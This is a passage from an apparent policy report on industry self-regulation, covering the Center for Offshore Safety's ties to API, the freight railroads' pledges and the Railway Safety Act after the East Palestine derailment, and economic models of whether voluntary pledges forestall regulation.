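The NRC is also planning fewer inspections, and Nieh has justified this by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If the NRC inspects less because it trusts INPO, a company that stays outside INPO could get less scrutiny from both.

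## The Center for Offshore Safety

The offshore oil industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety in March 2011, less than a year after the Deepwater Horizon explosion. Two months earlier, the presidential commission on the spill had recommended an industry safety body modeled on INPO, the nuclear operators' safety body. The commission wanted the new body to be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, but the industry made it part of API. The Center has made safety audits more consistent. However, most companies in the Gulf have not joined, and its accident figures are of little use for judging the risk of another blowout.

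### Why the commission wanted a body separate from API

The American Petroleum Institute (API) has written technical standards since 1924, and it lobbies for about 600 oil and gas companies. The Interior Department has often copied API's standards into federal regulations because API's engineers know the equipment well. But the companies that pay for safety equipment have a reason to keep the standards modest. One industry representative told the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling that API's proposals increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost any company could meet.

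API had also used a standard to hold off a regulation, as Nieves-Zárate recounts in *Organizational Responses of Transnational Private Regulators after Major Accidents* (2023), a chapter in a book edited by Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz. In 1991 the offshore regulator began trying to make safety management systems compulsory. API asked it to wait while the industry wrote a standard. The regulator agreed, and in 1993 API published Recommended Practice 75, which was voluntary. The regulator tried again in 2009. In comments sent seven months before the explosion, API argued that the industry had an admirable safety record and that the standard should stay voluntary.

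The commissioners concluded that the American Petroleum Institute (API) was "culturally ill-suited to drive a safety revolution", as quoted in Oil Change International's *API is Compromised, Says Deepwater Report*. They had been blunter in December 2010, saying that the new institute "cannot be the American Petroleum Institute", according to notes on their presentation by Bud's Offshore Energy (2010), a former federal offshore official's blog. API replied that one accident should not cast doubt on the whole industry, and Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reported that API was already developing its own deepwater safety program.

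The commissioners did not want self-policing to replace regulation, and they gave two examples of what could go wrong. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program. The commission's chairman called the program "fundamentally flawed" when he ended it during the 2008 financial crisis. The Environmental Protection Agency held back from regulating coal ash while electric utilities followed a voluntary plan. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

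### What the industry built

The center belongs to the API division that develops standards. API approves the center's board members, charter and annual plans, and reviews the material the center produces for companies and the public. Oil companies, drilling contractors, service companies and trade associations have seats on the board, but offshore workers do not.

| What the commission recommended | What the industry built |
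|---|---|
| Separate from API and every other advocacy group | A unit of API |
| Led by chief executives and their boards | A board of up to 24 industry representatives, subject to API's approval |
| Regular audits that also assess safety culture | Outside firms audit safety management systems, and the center accredits the firms |
| Rewards and sanctions | Awards and certificates; federal regulators impose the penalties |
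| Companies compare their safety records, and might have to give audit scores to their insurers | Members share incident reports anonymously; audit reports go to the federal regulator |
| An outside evaluation of its effect on safety after five years | Federal regulators can audit its accreditation work |
| Possibly compulsory, if it proved effective | Voluntary, except for API members that operate offshore |

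Housing the center within API let it start quickly, because API already had money, technical experts and a standard that companies knew. A new organization would have had to persuade dozens of competing companies to pay for it. But the center resembles the chemical industry's Responsible Care more than it does INPO, which has peer inspections and private ratings.

The center's main public event is an annual forum where participants vote on a safety award. According to Maritime Magazines' *Celebrating Offshore Safety*, the 2023 winners were Occidental Petroleum, for protecting workers from extreme heat, and the drilling contractor Valaris, for turning one of its offshore units into a training rig. Both programs sound useful, but an award puts no pressure on a company that is doing badly on safety.

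### How the center became part of federal regulation

In the first round of audits under the 2010 safety management rule, companies could use their own employees as auditors. Audit methods and reports varied so much that the federal safety bureau could not tell whether many of the safety management systems worked. In November 2013 the bureau announced action against 12 companies and ordered five of them to halt operations because they had not submitted their audit plans and audits.

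The center started accrediting audit firms in 2012. Its director, Charlie Williams, a retired Shell engineer, described the process in *SEMS, safety audits loom large after recent government mandates* (2015). The center reviews a firm's procedures and the skills and impartiality of its auditors, then watches the firm audit an oil company. Williams estimated that at least 95 per cent of companies, including many nonmembers, had used the center's audit tools in the first round.

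In 2013 the safety bureau revised its rule to require companies to hire an outside auditor accredited by a body the bureau had approved. The revised rule also required companies to follow three of the center's documents. In June 2015 the bureau approved the center as the first accrediting body, and it was still the only one in 2021. Even an oil company that has never joined the center must therefore use auditors the center has accredited.

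In the 1990s, API's standard helped prevent a rule, whereas the industry's program now helps the government carry out a binding one. But API also wrote the standard on which the current rule is based, and it controls the body that decides who may audit companies against it. Nieves-Zárate concludes that API gained influence after the disaster because it now helps supervise companies as well as write their rules. She attributes this to API's expertise and resources, which the safety bureau needed.

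The regulations call for independent auditors but set no test for whether they are independent of the companies they audit. The center's own criteria cover impartiality, but a unit of the trade association applies them. The regulations also provide no penalties for an accrediting body that does its job badly.

The bureau could make up for this by checking the audits itself. It can inspect a company's safety management system, order an extra audit or conduct one. The Chemical Safety Board warned in 2016 that unless the bureau independently assessed the audits, the arrangement could "devolve into ineffective industry self-regulation". Nieves-Zárate found little public evidence of how the bureau had used these powers. The bureau's 2019 enforcement policy deals mostly with missing or late documents, which are the easiest violations to prove. She adds that officials who never audit a company miss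 a chance to develop expertise.

### What the audits found

The bureau was pleased with the second round of audits, which covered 60 safety management systems. In October 2017 it credited the center with making the reports consistent enough to analyze. It complained mainly that auditors had assessed the systems in general terms instead of concentrating on the riskiest work.

An analysis of 52 systems in the third round, which ended in 2019, found that every company had written one. The harder part was using it, and half the deficiencies involved failures to put policies and procedures into practice. More than 60 per cent fell into five areas that had also caused trouble in the previous round:

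- safe work practices
- the condition of equipment
- hazard analysis
- operating procedures
- managing changes

Auditors still worked mainly from a checklist. Repeated deficiencies may mean auditors had become better at finding them, or companies were slow to fix them. The bureau had said it would compare audit results with accident records, which might have settled the question, but it had not done so by the time of Nieves-Zárate's study.

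The center was sometimes more open about these results than the government. Between 2015 and 2019 the bureau published very little about the audits. The center's performance report for 2019 included an analysis of 47 of them, from members and non-members, based on data the bureau had supplied without company names. Its members did another analysis in 2023 and discussed the results with a bureau official at a public session in 2024, according to the Offshore Technology Conference's *Center for Offshore Safety*.

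### Who belongs

The center at first admitted only companies that worked in deep water. It opened to the rest of the offshore industry in 2015, but most companies stayed out.

| | Working in the Gulf, 2016 | Members, May 2016 | Members, March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators (oil companies that run wells and platforms) | About 75 | 14 | 11 |
| Drilling contractors | 17 | 6 | 3 |
| Service and supply companies | More than 1,000 | 10 | 4 |

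Most members are large, so they do much more of the work than these numbers suggest. In 2024 they accounted for 78 per cent of oil and gas activity in federal waters, a figure that Bud's Offshore Energy checked against the government's record of hours worked.

Around 2021 the center tried to attract smaller companies by cutting its fees. According to Hart Energy's promotional article *Safety First, Safety Always*, it dropped dues for API members, who had been paying both organizations, and set a flat fee of $5,000 for others. Four companies joined, including Apache and Arena Offshore. But the companies still outside in the 2024 data included LLOG, W&T and Cox, which had by far the most safety violations that year. They also included the drilling contractors Noble, Seadrill and Transocean, the owner of the Deepwater Horizon. For companies of this size $5,000 is trivial, so cost is unlikely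 to be the main reason they stayed out.

### The National Academies' proposal and Williams's reply

In May 2016 a National Academies committee called for an independent organization devoted to offshore safety, with no lobbying role. It suggested creating one by separating the center from API and said that every company working offshore could be required to join, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Report calls for independent offshore oil and gas safety organization* (2016).

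The National Academies' *Beyond Compliance* said the center was making important contributions but argued that its tie to API raised questions about its objectivity, because the public sees API as an advocate for its members rather than an organization that looks for their weaknesses. The report also suggested that some companies might be staying out because members had to undergo regular audits and share the results. If so, lower fees won't persuade them to join. A safety body should particularly want to include companies that avoid scrutiny, which is a good argument for compulsory membership.

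Williams replied that the center was already working in all the areas the committee had identified. "We'd love for everybody to be a member," he said in Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety* (2016), but companies didn't have to join to benefit, he added, because the center published its safety management and audit documents free online. The near-universal use of its audit tools supports him. But companies can use the free documents without having to report their accidents or answer to their competitors for a poor record. His reply, as the journal reported it, did not address the committee's objection to API's control.

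Ten years later, the center is still part of API and most of its membership is still voluntary. The committee's recommendations were not binding, and the safety bureau already had an accrediting body it was satisfied with.

### What the accident figures show

The center collects accident and close-call data from its members and has published annual performance reports since 2015. The first report, covering 2013, recorded no deaths, no losses of well control and no spills of 10,000 gallons or more among members in the Gulf, according to Breaking Energy's *Making Offshore Operations Even Safer* (2015). The center's press release in Oil & Gas Online (2015) quoted Williams as saying the industry was "even safer than before".

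Russell Holmes, a former Coast Guard captain who now runs the center, gives similar figures for 2023 in *COS Safety Shares are advancing offshore safety through transparency*. Members worked 55.5 million hours without a death or a well control incident in the center's Level 1 or Level 2 categories. They had cut incidents involving cranes and other lifting equipment by 51 per cent since 2020. The center's first report had named lifting as one of the three areas that most needed improvement, so this may be real progress. Holmes gives much of the credit to Safety Shares, one-page anonymous accounts of accidents and close calls that crews can discuss before a job, but he doesn't compare companies that use them with companies that don't.

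Members' record of no deaths in 2023 is weak evidence that they are safer than non-members. Federal data show no occupational deaths among non-members that year either. From 2020 to 2024, the whole industry had 12 such deaths, in at most nine accidents. If members, who did 78 per cent of the work, had been exactly as safe as everyone else, they would have had about a 25 per cent chance of going any one year without a fatal accident.

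The center's reports included only three of those 12 deaths. Bud's Offshore Energy praises the center for strengthening companies' safety management systems and spreading good practices, but says it has "fallen short" in gathering the data needed to judge the industry's safety. At least six of the nine missing deaths, including four in a helicopter crash, happened at non-members' facilities, so a report on members would leave them out. But the center also reported no deaths in 2024, although one worker died during an operation for a member. That error is more serious because a death is the easiest kind of accident to verify.

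Members may really be safer than non-members, since they had far fewer than 78 per cent of the deaths even after correcting for this omission. The numbers are too small to be sure, and large companies might have had better records even without the center. But if members are safer, the center's figures make the whole industry look safer than it is, and the companies with the most to learn do not belong to it.

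The federal data on injuries and deaths are better than the center's. Companies must report injuries and deaths to the government every year, along with hours worked, as BSEE's *Safety and Environmental Performance Trends for Industry Benchmarking* (2025) explains. These reports have covered at least 99 per cent of companies since 2014, according to the National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023). The center's data are more useful for the details and causes of close calls.

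Losses of well control are the incidents most relevant to a disaster like Deepwater Horizon, and they are common enough to count. The government recorded 79 in the Gulf between 1996 and 2009, or five to six a year, so several years with none among companies doing most of the drilling would be encouraging. But the center's figures are hard to compare with the older ones because they exclude companies that never joined, depend on voluntary reports, and in 2023 covered only two categories of incident. A decline in crane accidents is even weaker evidence about blowouts, although it matters for its own sake. Bud's Offshore Energy, written by a former official, rejects the common complaint that the industry has concentrated too much on everyday accidents, because falls, dropped objects and helicopter crashes keep hurting people.

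He proposes that an organization with no ties to an industry lobby should collect the data, that every operating company should have to take part, and that someone should audit the submissions. He would also name the companies responsible for the most serious incidents. Holmes argues that anonymity encourages companies to share what went wrong. That is a good reason to keep close calls anonymous, since nobody else may ever learn of them, but a weaker reason to withhold names after a death, which the company has to report to the government anyway.

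### The center and its regulator in 2026

The center has kept expanding its services. In May 2025 it certified the safety management system of HWCG, a consortium that keeps equipment ready to cap blown-out wells, according to HSE Review's *HWCG Holdings awarded for Safety and Environmental Management System* (2025). Later that year it introduced a training series on the fourth edition of API's safety management standard, according to Offshore Engineer's *A Foundation for Stronger Offshore Performance* (2025).

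The government has also been changing its data. BSEE's *2020 2025 Performance Measures Data Table* (2026), published in August, explains that earlier tables mixed companies' reports with inspection records and other government data, which left readers unsure where a figure came from. SafeOCS (2026), a separate federal program for confidential safety reports, published a study of offshore safety valves in January.

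In July 2026 the Marine Minerals Administration took over the safety bureau's powers, including its authority over the center's accreditation work. The Chemical Safety Board wanted the audits checked independently, but after the staff cuts the new agency will probably find this harder and will have more reason to rely on the auditors API's center approves.

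## Freight railroads after East Palestine

On February 3, 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, a small town in eastern Ohio. Thirty-eight cars left the track, 11 of them carrying hazardous materials, and much of the wreck caught fire. Everyone within a mile had to leave. A few days later, emergency officials burned vinyl chloride, a toxic and flammable gas, from five tank cars because they feared an explosion.

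Within five weeks of the derailment, senators had introduced the Railway Safety Act and the large freight railroads had promised safety measures. Congress has still not passed the act. The railroads have mostly not kept their promise to join a federal system for reporting close calls, which is the easiest of their promises to check. Some of the others are hard to check.

### The investigation and the hearings

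The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot regulate railroads, found that a wheel bearing had overheated until an axle failed. Railroads look for hot bearings with trackside detectors. The train passed several that recorded the bearing getting warmer, but no reading was high enough for Norfolk Southern to require a stop, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Freight Rail Safety Issues in the 119th Congress* (2026). The NTSB's preliminary report put the last of these readings at 103 degrees Fahrenheit above the air temperature. The company required a stop at 170. The next detector was about 20 miles farther on, in East Palestine, where it was too late to stop the train before it derailed.

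The NTSB published its final report in June 2024, almost 17 months after the accident. It recommended that the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railroad safety, set minimum requirements for where railroads place detectors and the temperatures at which railroads must act. It also found gaps in firefighters' training. The investigators concluded that burning the vinyl chloride had been unnecessary. Officials had acted on advice from Norfolk Southern and its contractors, as Senator Maria Cantwell recounts in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee.

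Norfolk Southern's chief executive, Alan Shaw, testified before a Senate committee on March 9, 2023, and members of both chambers held many more hearings. The senators who questioned Shaw had only the preliminary findings, so they could not have established whether the burn was necessary or which alarm threshold would have detected the failing bearing. But they could make him say publicly, while the accident was still in the news, what his company would do.

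Shaw said he was "determined to make this right". The Association of American Railroads, the railroads' trade group, had announced most of its pledges the day before. The hearing probably helped prompt the pledges, though Transportation Secretary Pete Buttigieg was also pressing the companies and the Senate bill had been introduced a week earlier.

*Rail safety reform overdue*, published in Ohio's Times Leader in August 2025, used Shaw's words against the company, which he had already left.

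### More detectors and a common threshold

Class I railroads, the largest freight companies, earn more than 90 per cent of the industry's revenue. In March 2023 they promised to install about 1,000 more bearing detectors. This would cut the average spacing to 15 miles on the routes that carry the most hazardous cargo, or 20 miles where they also had acoustic detectors, which pick up the sound of failing bearings.

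Outsiders cannot easily tell how far the railroads have got in keeping their promise to space bearing detectors more closely. Federal regulations do not require the detectors, so a railroad that falls behind schedule breaks no federal rule. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed the industry's written standard as one detector every 40 miles on key routes. A railroad could therefore return to wider spacing without violating even the industry's own rules, though the standard does not prove that companies broke their promise, because they can exceed it.

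Placing detectors closer together might have helped at East Palestine. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio said a detector every 15 miles "would have made all the difference in the world" (Spence, *Congress makes big push to improve rail safety*). A detector five miles before the town would have given the crew more time if the bearing was already hot enough there to set off the alarm.

The railroads also agreed on a common alarm threshold, under which they would stop and inspect a train whenever a bearing was more than 170 degrees above the air temperature. No federal regulation sets such a threshold. Norfolk Southern already used the 170-degree threshold, and it would not have stopped the East Palestine train when the bearing was 103 degrees above the air temperature. The companies also promised to study how to use trends across several detectors, which was more relevant because this bearing had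 been heating up from one detector to the next.

### How close call reporting works

The FRA pays for the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), which began as a trial in 2007 and is modeled on an aviation system that dates from 1976. A railroad worker who makes a mistake or notices something unsafe sends a report to NASA, which has no authority over the worker or the employer. A team of union, management and FRA representatives then looks for the causes and recommends a remedy.

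The employer agrees not to discipline the worker for breaking procedure. According to CBS News' *Railroad companies fail to join safety program after toxic Ohio derailment*, this protection does not apply if someone got hurt, if hazardous material escaped or if the worker willfully broke the law, for example by drinking on the job.

Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, and several dozen small railroads take part in the system. Together they had about 32,000 workers in it in January 2024, while the big freight railroads that had stayed out employed more than 100,000, according to Fortune (2024).

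The FRA reports that participating railroads had about 20 per cent fewer accidents per million train miles after they joined, while other railroads improved by 3 per cent over the same period. But, as with Responsible Care, the companies that chose to join may have been improving anyway. Most participants are passenger or small freight railroads, so a large freight network may not get the same benefit.

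One railroad had employees act out scenarios from the system's reports and discuss them with instructors, and others copied this training. In 2022 participating railroads told Congress's auditors that the reports had revealed hazards they had not known about.

### The dispute over discipline

The large railroads said in March 2023 that they would all join the federal close call reporting system. The head of a coalition of transportation unions called this "an important step", according to FreightWaves' *Class I railroads pledge to sign on to federal close call reporting*. By August the talks had stalled, mainly over how many violations a worker could report and still escape discipline. The railroads told the government that they remained committed to joining an "appropriate" system.

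The railroads feared that workers would use reports to the federal system to excuse the same violation repeatedly. Vince Verna, a union official who took part in the negotiations, said the companies' representatives called it a "get-out-of-jail-free" program, while he called it "a don't-shoot-the-messenger program". The railroads also considered the system slow and no better than their own safety hotlines. Unions replied that workers avoid those hotlines because they fear retaliation.

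The railroads' concern is reasonable, since an engineer who runs through three stop signals is dangerous even if he reports all three. Aviation regulators also limit protection, and will not waive a penalty for a pilot they have found in violation during the previous five years. But a worker who has used up his protection has good reason to keep quiet about his next mistake, and the railroad may never hear of it. Reports from workers who repeat a mistake are also the most likely to reveal a badly placed signal or an impossible schedule.

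Unions have also treated the program as negotiable. Amtrak's unions temporarily withdrew from it during a dispute over contracts and a new zero-tolerance policy. They had not yet rejoined in April 2016, when a train hit a backhoe near Chester, Pennsylvania, and killed two workers. The NTSB found more than two dozen unsafe conditions there and said a close call program could have prevented the accident.

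### The partial trials

In January 2024, Norfolk Southern became the first large railroad to start a trial after the derailment. The trial covered engineers and conductors in Atlanta, Elkhart in Indiana, and Roanoke in Virginia. Separate trials for train dispatchers at Norfolk Southern and BNSF began later. The FRA set up a working group of railroads, unions and officials to settle the remaining disputes, but disbanded it in March 2025. Jim Mathews, who represented passengers in the group, quotes the agency as saying it had reached an "impasse" (Mathews (2025), in *Confidential Reporting*).

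By August 2025 no large freight railroad had fully joined the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS). BNSF's trial ended on September 30 because the company, the dispatchers' union (ATDA) and the FRA could not agree on terms for continuing it. Norfolk Southern extended its dispatchers' trial to August 11, 2026, according to the union's statement *C3RS pilot program to end at BNSF, but continue at NS* (2025).

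The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) covers a trial at three terminals of an unnamed large railroad, and the details match Norfolk Southern's trial. Safety managers took an active part, but many workers did not trust the promise of protection from discipline, and their reports often lacked the detail that the review teams needed. The railroad planned the trial to last 12 months, and it had dropped earlier safety initiatives after the same period. The FRA's original trial lasted five years. Workers learn to trust such a system by seeing that colleagues who report mistakes keep their jobs, so a short trial is likely to look less successful than a permanent program.

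Each terminal also had its own review team. One team found that outdated terminology was causing a safety problem and corrected it locally. When the evaluators asked, its members agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem, but they had not proposed a wider fix. A railroad that joined fully could share such lessons across thousands of miles of track.

In April 2026 the FRA added to its regulations some exemptions that participating railroads could previously get only through waivers. The change makes joining easier but does not require it.

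### The Railway Safety Act in Congress

Ohio's senators, the Democrat Sherrod Brown and the Republican JD Vance, introduced the Railway Safety Act on March 1, 2023. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it 16 to 11 in May, with only two Republicans in favor. A year after the derailment, Brown and Vance were confident they had the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But the Democratic majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had not committed to a floor vote, according to NOTUS's *Why the Rail Safety Push Stalled Out in Congress*.

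Republican leaders in the House wanted to wait for the NTSB's final report. This was reasonable, since the investigators might have found something unexpected, but it used up most of the time available to pass the bill. After the report came out in June 2024, neither chamber voted on the bill, and it expired in January 2025.

Members of the House introduced new rail safety bills in 2025, including a Railway Safety Act, and Cantwell urged Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee's new Republican chairman, to act. On February 24, 2026, Cantwell and Husted introduced another Senate version. No earlier Senate version had reached a floor vote, according to *Senators introduce new version of Railway Safety Act* (Trains, 2026). Husted said the sponsors had consulted the industry and narrowed the bill. The office of Senator John Fetterman, another sponsor, called it "nearly identical" to the 2023 bill, according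 to *Bipartisan Railway Safety Act reintroduced in the Senate* (Safety+Health).

In March, a senior White House official told Spence that President Donald Trump supported the bill. Vance, its original Republican sponsor, was now vice president.

Congress has to renew federal highway and transit programs every few years, so supporters tried to attach the act to a renewal bill. On May 21, 2026, the House transportation committee voted 54 to 11 to add it to a five-year highway bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, over the chairman's objections. As amended, the bill would also require every large railroad to take part in close call reporting.

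The committee's bill is weaker than the Senate's 2023 version in some respects:

| | Current rules | Senate committee, 2023 | House committee, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing detectors on main lines | Not required | Every 15 miles, or 20 with acoustic detectors | Same as in 2023 |
| Crew on most freight trains | Two, by regulation | Two, by statute | Two, by statute |
| Last date for older tank cars carrying certain flammable liquids | May 2029 | December 2027 | December 2028 |
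| Maximum fine for an ordinary safety violation | $36,439 | $1 million | $50,000 |

*Railroads could propose an alternative to the detector spacing. The tank car dates leave out possible extensions. They apply to flammable liquids other than crude oil and ethanol.*

The delay has made the tank car provision less useful. One of the older cars ruptured at East Palestine, and about 20,000 are still in service. The original bill would have retired them by May 2025, four years earlier than current law requires. The House committee's version would bring the deadline forward by only four months.

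### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The Senate had trouble writing its own highway bill, partly because several committees share responsibility for it. On July 22, 2026, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked key Senate committees to add the Railway Safety Act to either the full highway bill or a temporary extension of existing programs. The next day, Senator Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican chair of the Senate's environment and public works committee, said she was leaning against putting it in an extension (Ogozalek and Marquette, 2026, *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language*).

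The extension was the bill most likely to pass, because without it the programs would have shut down on October 1. The Senate approved it 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026), an update from APTA, the public transit industry's association. Trump signed it on September 2. It kept the programs going until December 11 but did not include the Railway Safety Act.

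The act is still not law in early December 2026. The Senate has not voted on its version, and the full House has not voted on the highway bill that contains the House version. In *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, Davis (2026) counted fewer than 20 working days left in the current Congress as of November 6 and thought a House vote unlikely. Supporters could still try to attach the measure to another extension. Otherwise it will expire on January 3, 2027, and they will have to reintroduce it.

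Their prospects should be better then, because Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Cantwell, who is about to lead the Commerce Committee again, said the act was "absolutely" a priority (Datoc and Sivak, 2026, *Rail safety legislation within reach for Senate Democrats*). Rick Larsen, the Democrat in line to chair the House transportation committee, wants to start from the BUILD Act. Davis, who writes for a transportation advocacy group, would rather start over, but he objects to how the bill spends highway money.

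### The argument over crew size

The railroads mainly object that much of the act has nothing to do with what went wrong. The House committee's chairman, Sam Graves, pointed out that the East Palestine train had three people in its cab. The NTSB did not fault any of them. In 2019 the FRA dropped a proposed two-person minimum because the available data did not show that one-person crews were less safe. Railroads want to settle crew size in contract talks with the unions. Current contracts require two people at most large railroads.

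The unions see the derailment as a sign of wider safety problems. SMART, the conductors' union, wants two-person crews, limits on train length and stricter rules for hazardous cargo. Some unions also argue that job cuts and tight schedules have rushed the inspections in which workers might notice a defective bearing before a train leaves the yard. That would link staffing to the cause of the derailment, though it concerns inspectors more than the crew in the cab.

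The act's rules on detectors, inspections and tank cars are directly relevant to this derailment. The railroads are right that a second crew member would not have prevented it, but a law passed after an accident can reasonably deal with other dangers too. The close call system that the railroads promised to join would probably not have caught an overheating bearing between two detectors either.

An FRA regulation issued in April 2024 requires large railroads to use two-person crews on most trains. The agency proposed it in July 2022, before the derailment. A statute would make the requirement harder for a later administration to remove, which matters to the unions because railroads have explored one-person operation to cut costs.

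The FRA has had broad power to regulate railroad safety since 1970, so it could require detectors and set alarm thresholds without waiting for Congress. It therefore shares responsibility with Congress for the lack of a detector rule. Only Congress can raise the statutory maximum fines or bring forward the tank car deadline.

### Accident rates since 2022

The number of derailments rose in the year of the accident and then fell for two years, according to the FRA figures that the Congressional Research Service compiled:

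| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derailments on main lines | 292 | 310 | 295 | 295 |
| Derailments in yards and on sidings or industrial tracks | 937 | 1,000 | 818 | 681 |
| All derailments | 1,229 | 1,310 | 1,113 | 976 |
| Other train accidents | 669 | 676 | 660 | 589 |

*Excludes accidents at road crossings.*

In early 2024 Cantwell said that derailments had risen by more than 13 per cent since East Palestine. According to full-year figures, they rose by about 7 per cent from 2022 to 2023. By 2025 derailments were 21 per cent below their 2022 level, and the rate per train mile had also fallen, so the railroads can argue that safety improved without a new law.

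But nearly all of the improvement was in yards and on side tracks, where trains move slowly. Derailments have hardly changed on main lines, where the East Palestine train derailed and where the railroads promised to add detectors. There are about 300 main-line derailments a year, and chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about 17. Bearing failures cause only some of these derailments, so the detectors may have prevented a few without visibly changing the total.

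Death counts are even less useful for judging the pledges. Railroad accidents killed 963 people in 2024, but most were trespassers or people at road crossings. Hazardous material spilled from trains has killed no one in more than a decade, including at East Palestine.

### Did the pledges delay the law?

The industry cited its own measures while the bills were pending. Transport Topics, a trade newspaper, quoted the Association of American Railroads as saying that railroads had "diligently undertaken proactive measures" since the derailment. In October 2026 the News and Sentinel, a West Virginia newspaper, accused politicians of doing nothing while the industry made promises (*Bipartisan rail safety bill must not be ignored*, 2026).

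The sequence of events gives this explanation little support. The Senate committee approved the bill two months after the pledges. In early 2024, Cantwell pressed the full Senate to vote, citing the railroads' failure to join the close call system as they had promised.

Other obstacles are enough to explain the delay. Most Republicans on the Senate committee opposed the 2023 bill, the Democratic leader did not bring it to the floor, and House Republicans waited for the investigators. Freight railroads and their associations spent more than $33 million on lobbying in 2025. Emilia Sykes, an Ohio Democrat who co-sponsored a House bill that year, blamed the strength of the lobby and a lack of will in the White House. Even the president's support did not get the act into the 2026 extension. Most bills fail without any industry pledge to replace them, so this one's failure is weak evidence that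 the pledges mattered.

The pledges may have had more influence on what the bill contained. In May 2023 the Senate committee approved almost the same detector spacing that the railroads had promised in March, though the bill would have applied it to more track. Senators may have chosen a standard that companies had already said they could meet, or both may have relied on the same engineering advice. The pledges may also have made some legislators feel less urgency without saying so. One bill isn't enough evidence to tell, but researchers have run experiments on whether voluntary promises weaken support for a law.

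## Whether voluntary action reduces the pressure for law

An industry that fears a new law can try to make it less likely by voluntarily doing part of what the law would require. Companies clearly have a motive to do this, and economists have modeled when it benefits them. Political scientists have tested whether voluntary promises reduce public support for regulation, and the evidence is mixed. Voluntary action can also make a law more likely if it shows that a practice is workable and therefore easier to require.

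### When a pledge pays for the industry

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that companies can prevent a campaign for a law by improving their behavior enough beforehand. Organizing and lobbying take money and effort, so people will campaign only if they expect the law to be a large enough improvement on what companies already do.

Suppose a law would cost an industry $100 million and has a 50 per cent chance of passing, so its expected cost is $50 million. A pledge that costs $10 million to carry out cuts the chance to 20 per cent, and the expected cost of the law falls to $20 million. The industry has spent $10 million to save $30 million. In general, a pledge pays if

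cost of the pledge < cost of the law × reduction in the chance that it passes.

In this example, the pledge is worth making if it lowers the law's chance of passing by more than 10 percentage points. If the law had only a 5 per cent chance, even a pledge certain to stop it would save the industry just $5 million on average, so the industry would not spend $10 million on one. If companies reason this way, they will promise most when a law looks likely. The freight railroads announced their safety pledges a week after senators introduced the Railway Safety Act.

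Maxwell and colleagues also studied releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut their releases in response to higher membership. But conservationists can also embarrass or sue a company, so the threat of a new law may not fully explain the cuts. Even if it does, the finding shows only that companies respond to the threat, not that their response makes a law less likely.

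### When the public gains and when it loses

Suppose the same law would prevent harm worth $200 million. Without a pledge, the law has an even chance of passing, so the public's expected benefit is $100 million. With the pledge, the law's chance of passing falls to 20 per cent, and if it fails, the public gets only what the pledge delivers.

| Harm the pledge prevents if no law passes | Public's expected benefit | Change for the public | Change for the industry |
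|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $120 million | +$20 million | +$20 million |
| $60 million | $88 million | −$12 million | +$20 million |
| $30 million | $64 million | −$36 million | +$20 million |

*Assumes that the pledge adds nothing if the law passes.*

The public breaks even when the pledge prevents $75 million of harm, or three eighths of what the law would prevent. A pledge that prevents $60 million of harm saves the industry more than it costs the public, but the people who live near the hazard would still be worse off than under the law. The industry gains the same $20 million in every row, so it has no financial reason to promise more than it needs to stop the law.

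In the model by Maxwell and colleagues, people can still campaign for a law if the companies offer too little, which gives them some protection against a bad bargain. But they need to know what the companies will actually do, which was hard to check for the railroads' bearing detectors. The legislators who decide whether to drop a bill may also care less about the hazard than the people exposed to it.

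A voluntary measure can start sooner than a law, which matters a lot if the law would take years. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, model a contest in which activists can boycott a company and a regulator may or may not be able to step in. If there is no regulator, the possibility of self-regulation helps the activists, because they can get some improvement from the company without losing the chance of a law. It helps the company if there is a regulator, because the company can use self-regulation to avoid a stricter rule. They conclude in the abstract that self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays.

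Some voluntary programs forestall no law because none had a realistic chance of passing. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) considers programs in which the government offers companies publicity and modest technical help for meeting environmental goals. Lyon argues that these programs may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out an environmental tax, whereas earlier economists had treated them as an inexpensive way to avoid clumsy regulation. In that case the program achieves little, but the public would have got nothing without it. An observer who saw a weak program and no tax could easily conclude, wrongly, that the program had prevented the tax.

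### Which companies keep their promises

How much the public gains from a voluntary commitment depends on what companies do after making it. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) used data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act to examine when a commitment to self-regulate leads to better compliance and when it remains symbolic.

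Facilities were more likely to follow through on commitments to regulate themselves if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to follow through if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Short and Toffel think this is because self-regulation depends partly on a company's own sense that it ought to comply, which regulators can encourage or undermine. A manager who signs up to escape a penalty may lose interest once the threat has passed.

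This suggests that companies are less likely to keep pledges they make to forestall a law, because they make them under threat. The comparison is inexact because Short and Toffel studied companies already subject to a law, while the railroads faced a new one. But the railroads promised to join the close call reporting system when the pressure was greatest, and mostly failed to join it afterward. If legislators drop a bill because of a pledge, they may also prevent the inspections that would have made companies more likely to keep the pledge.

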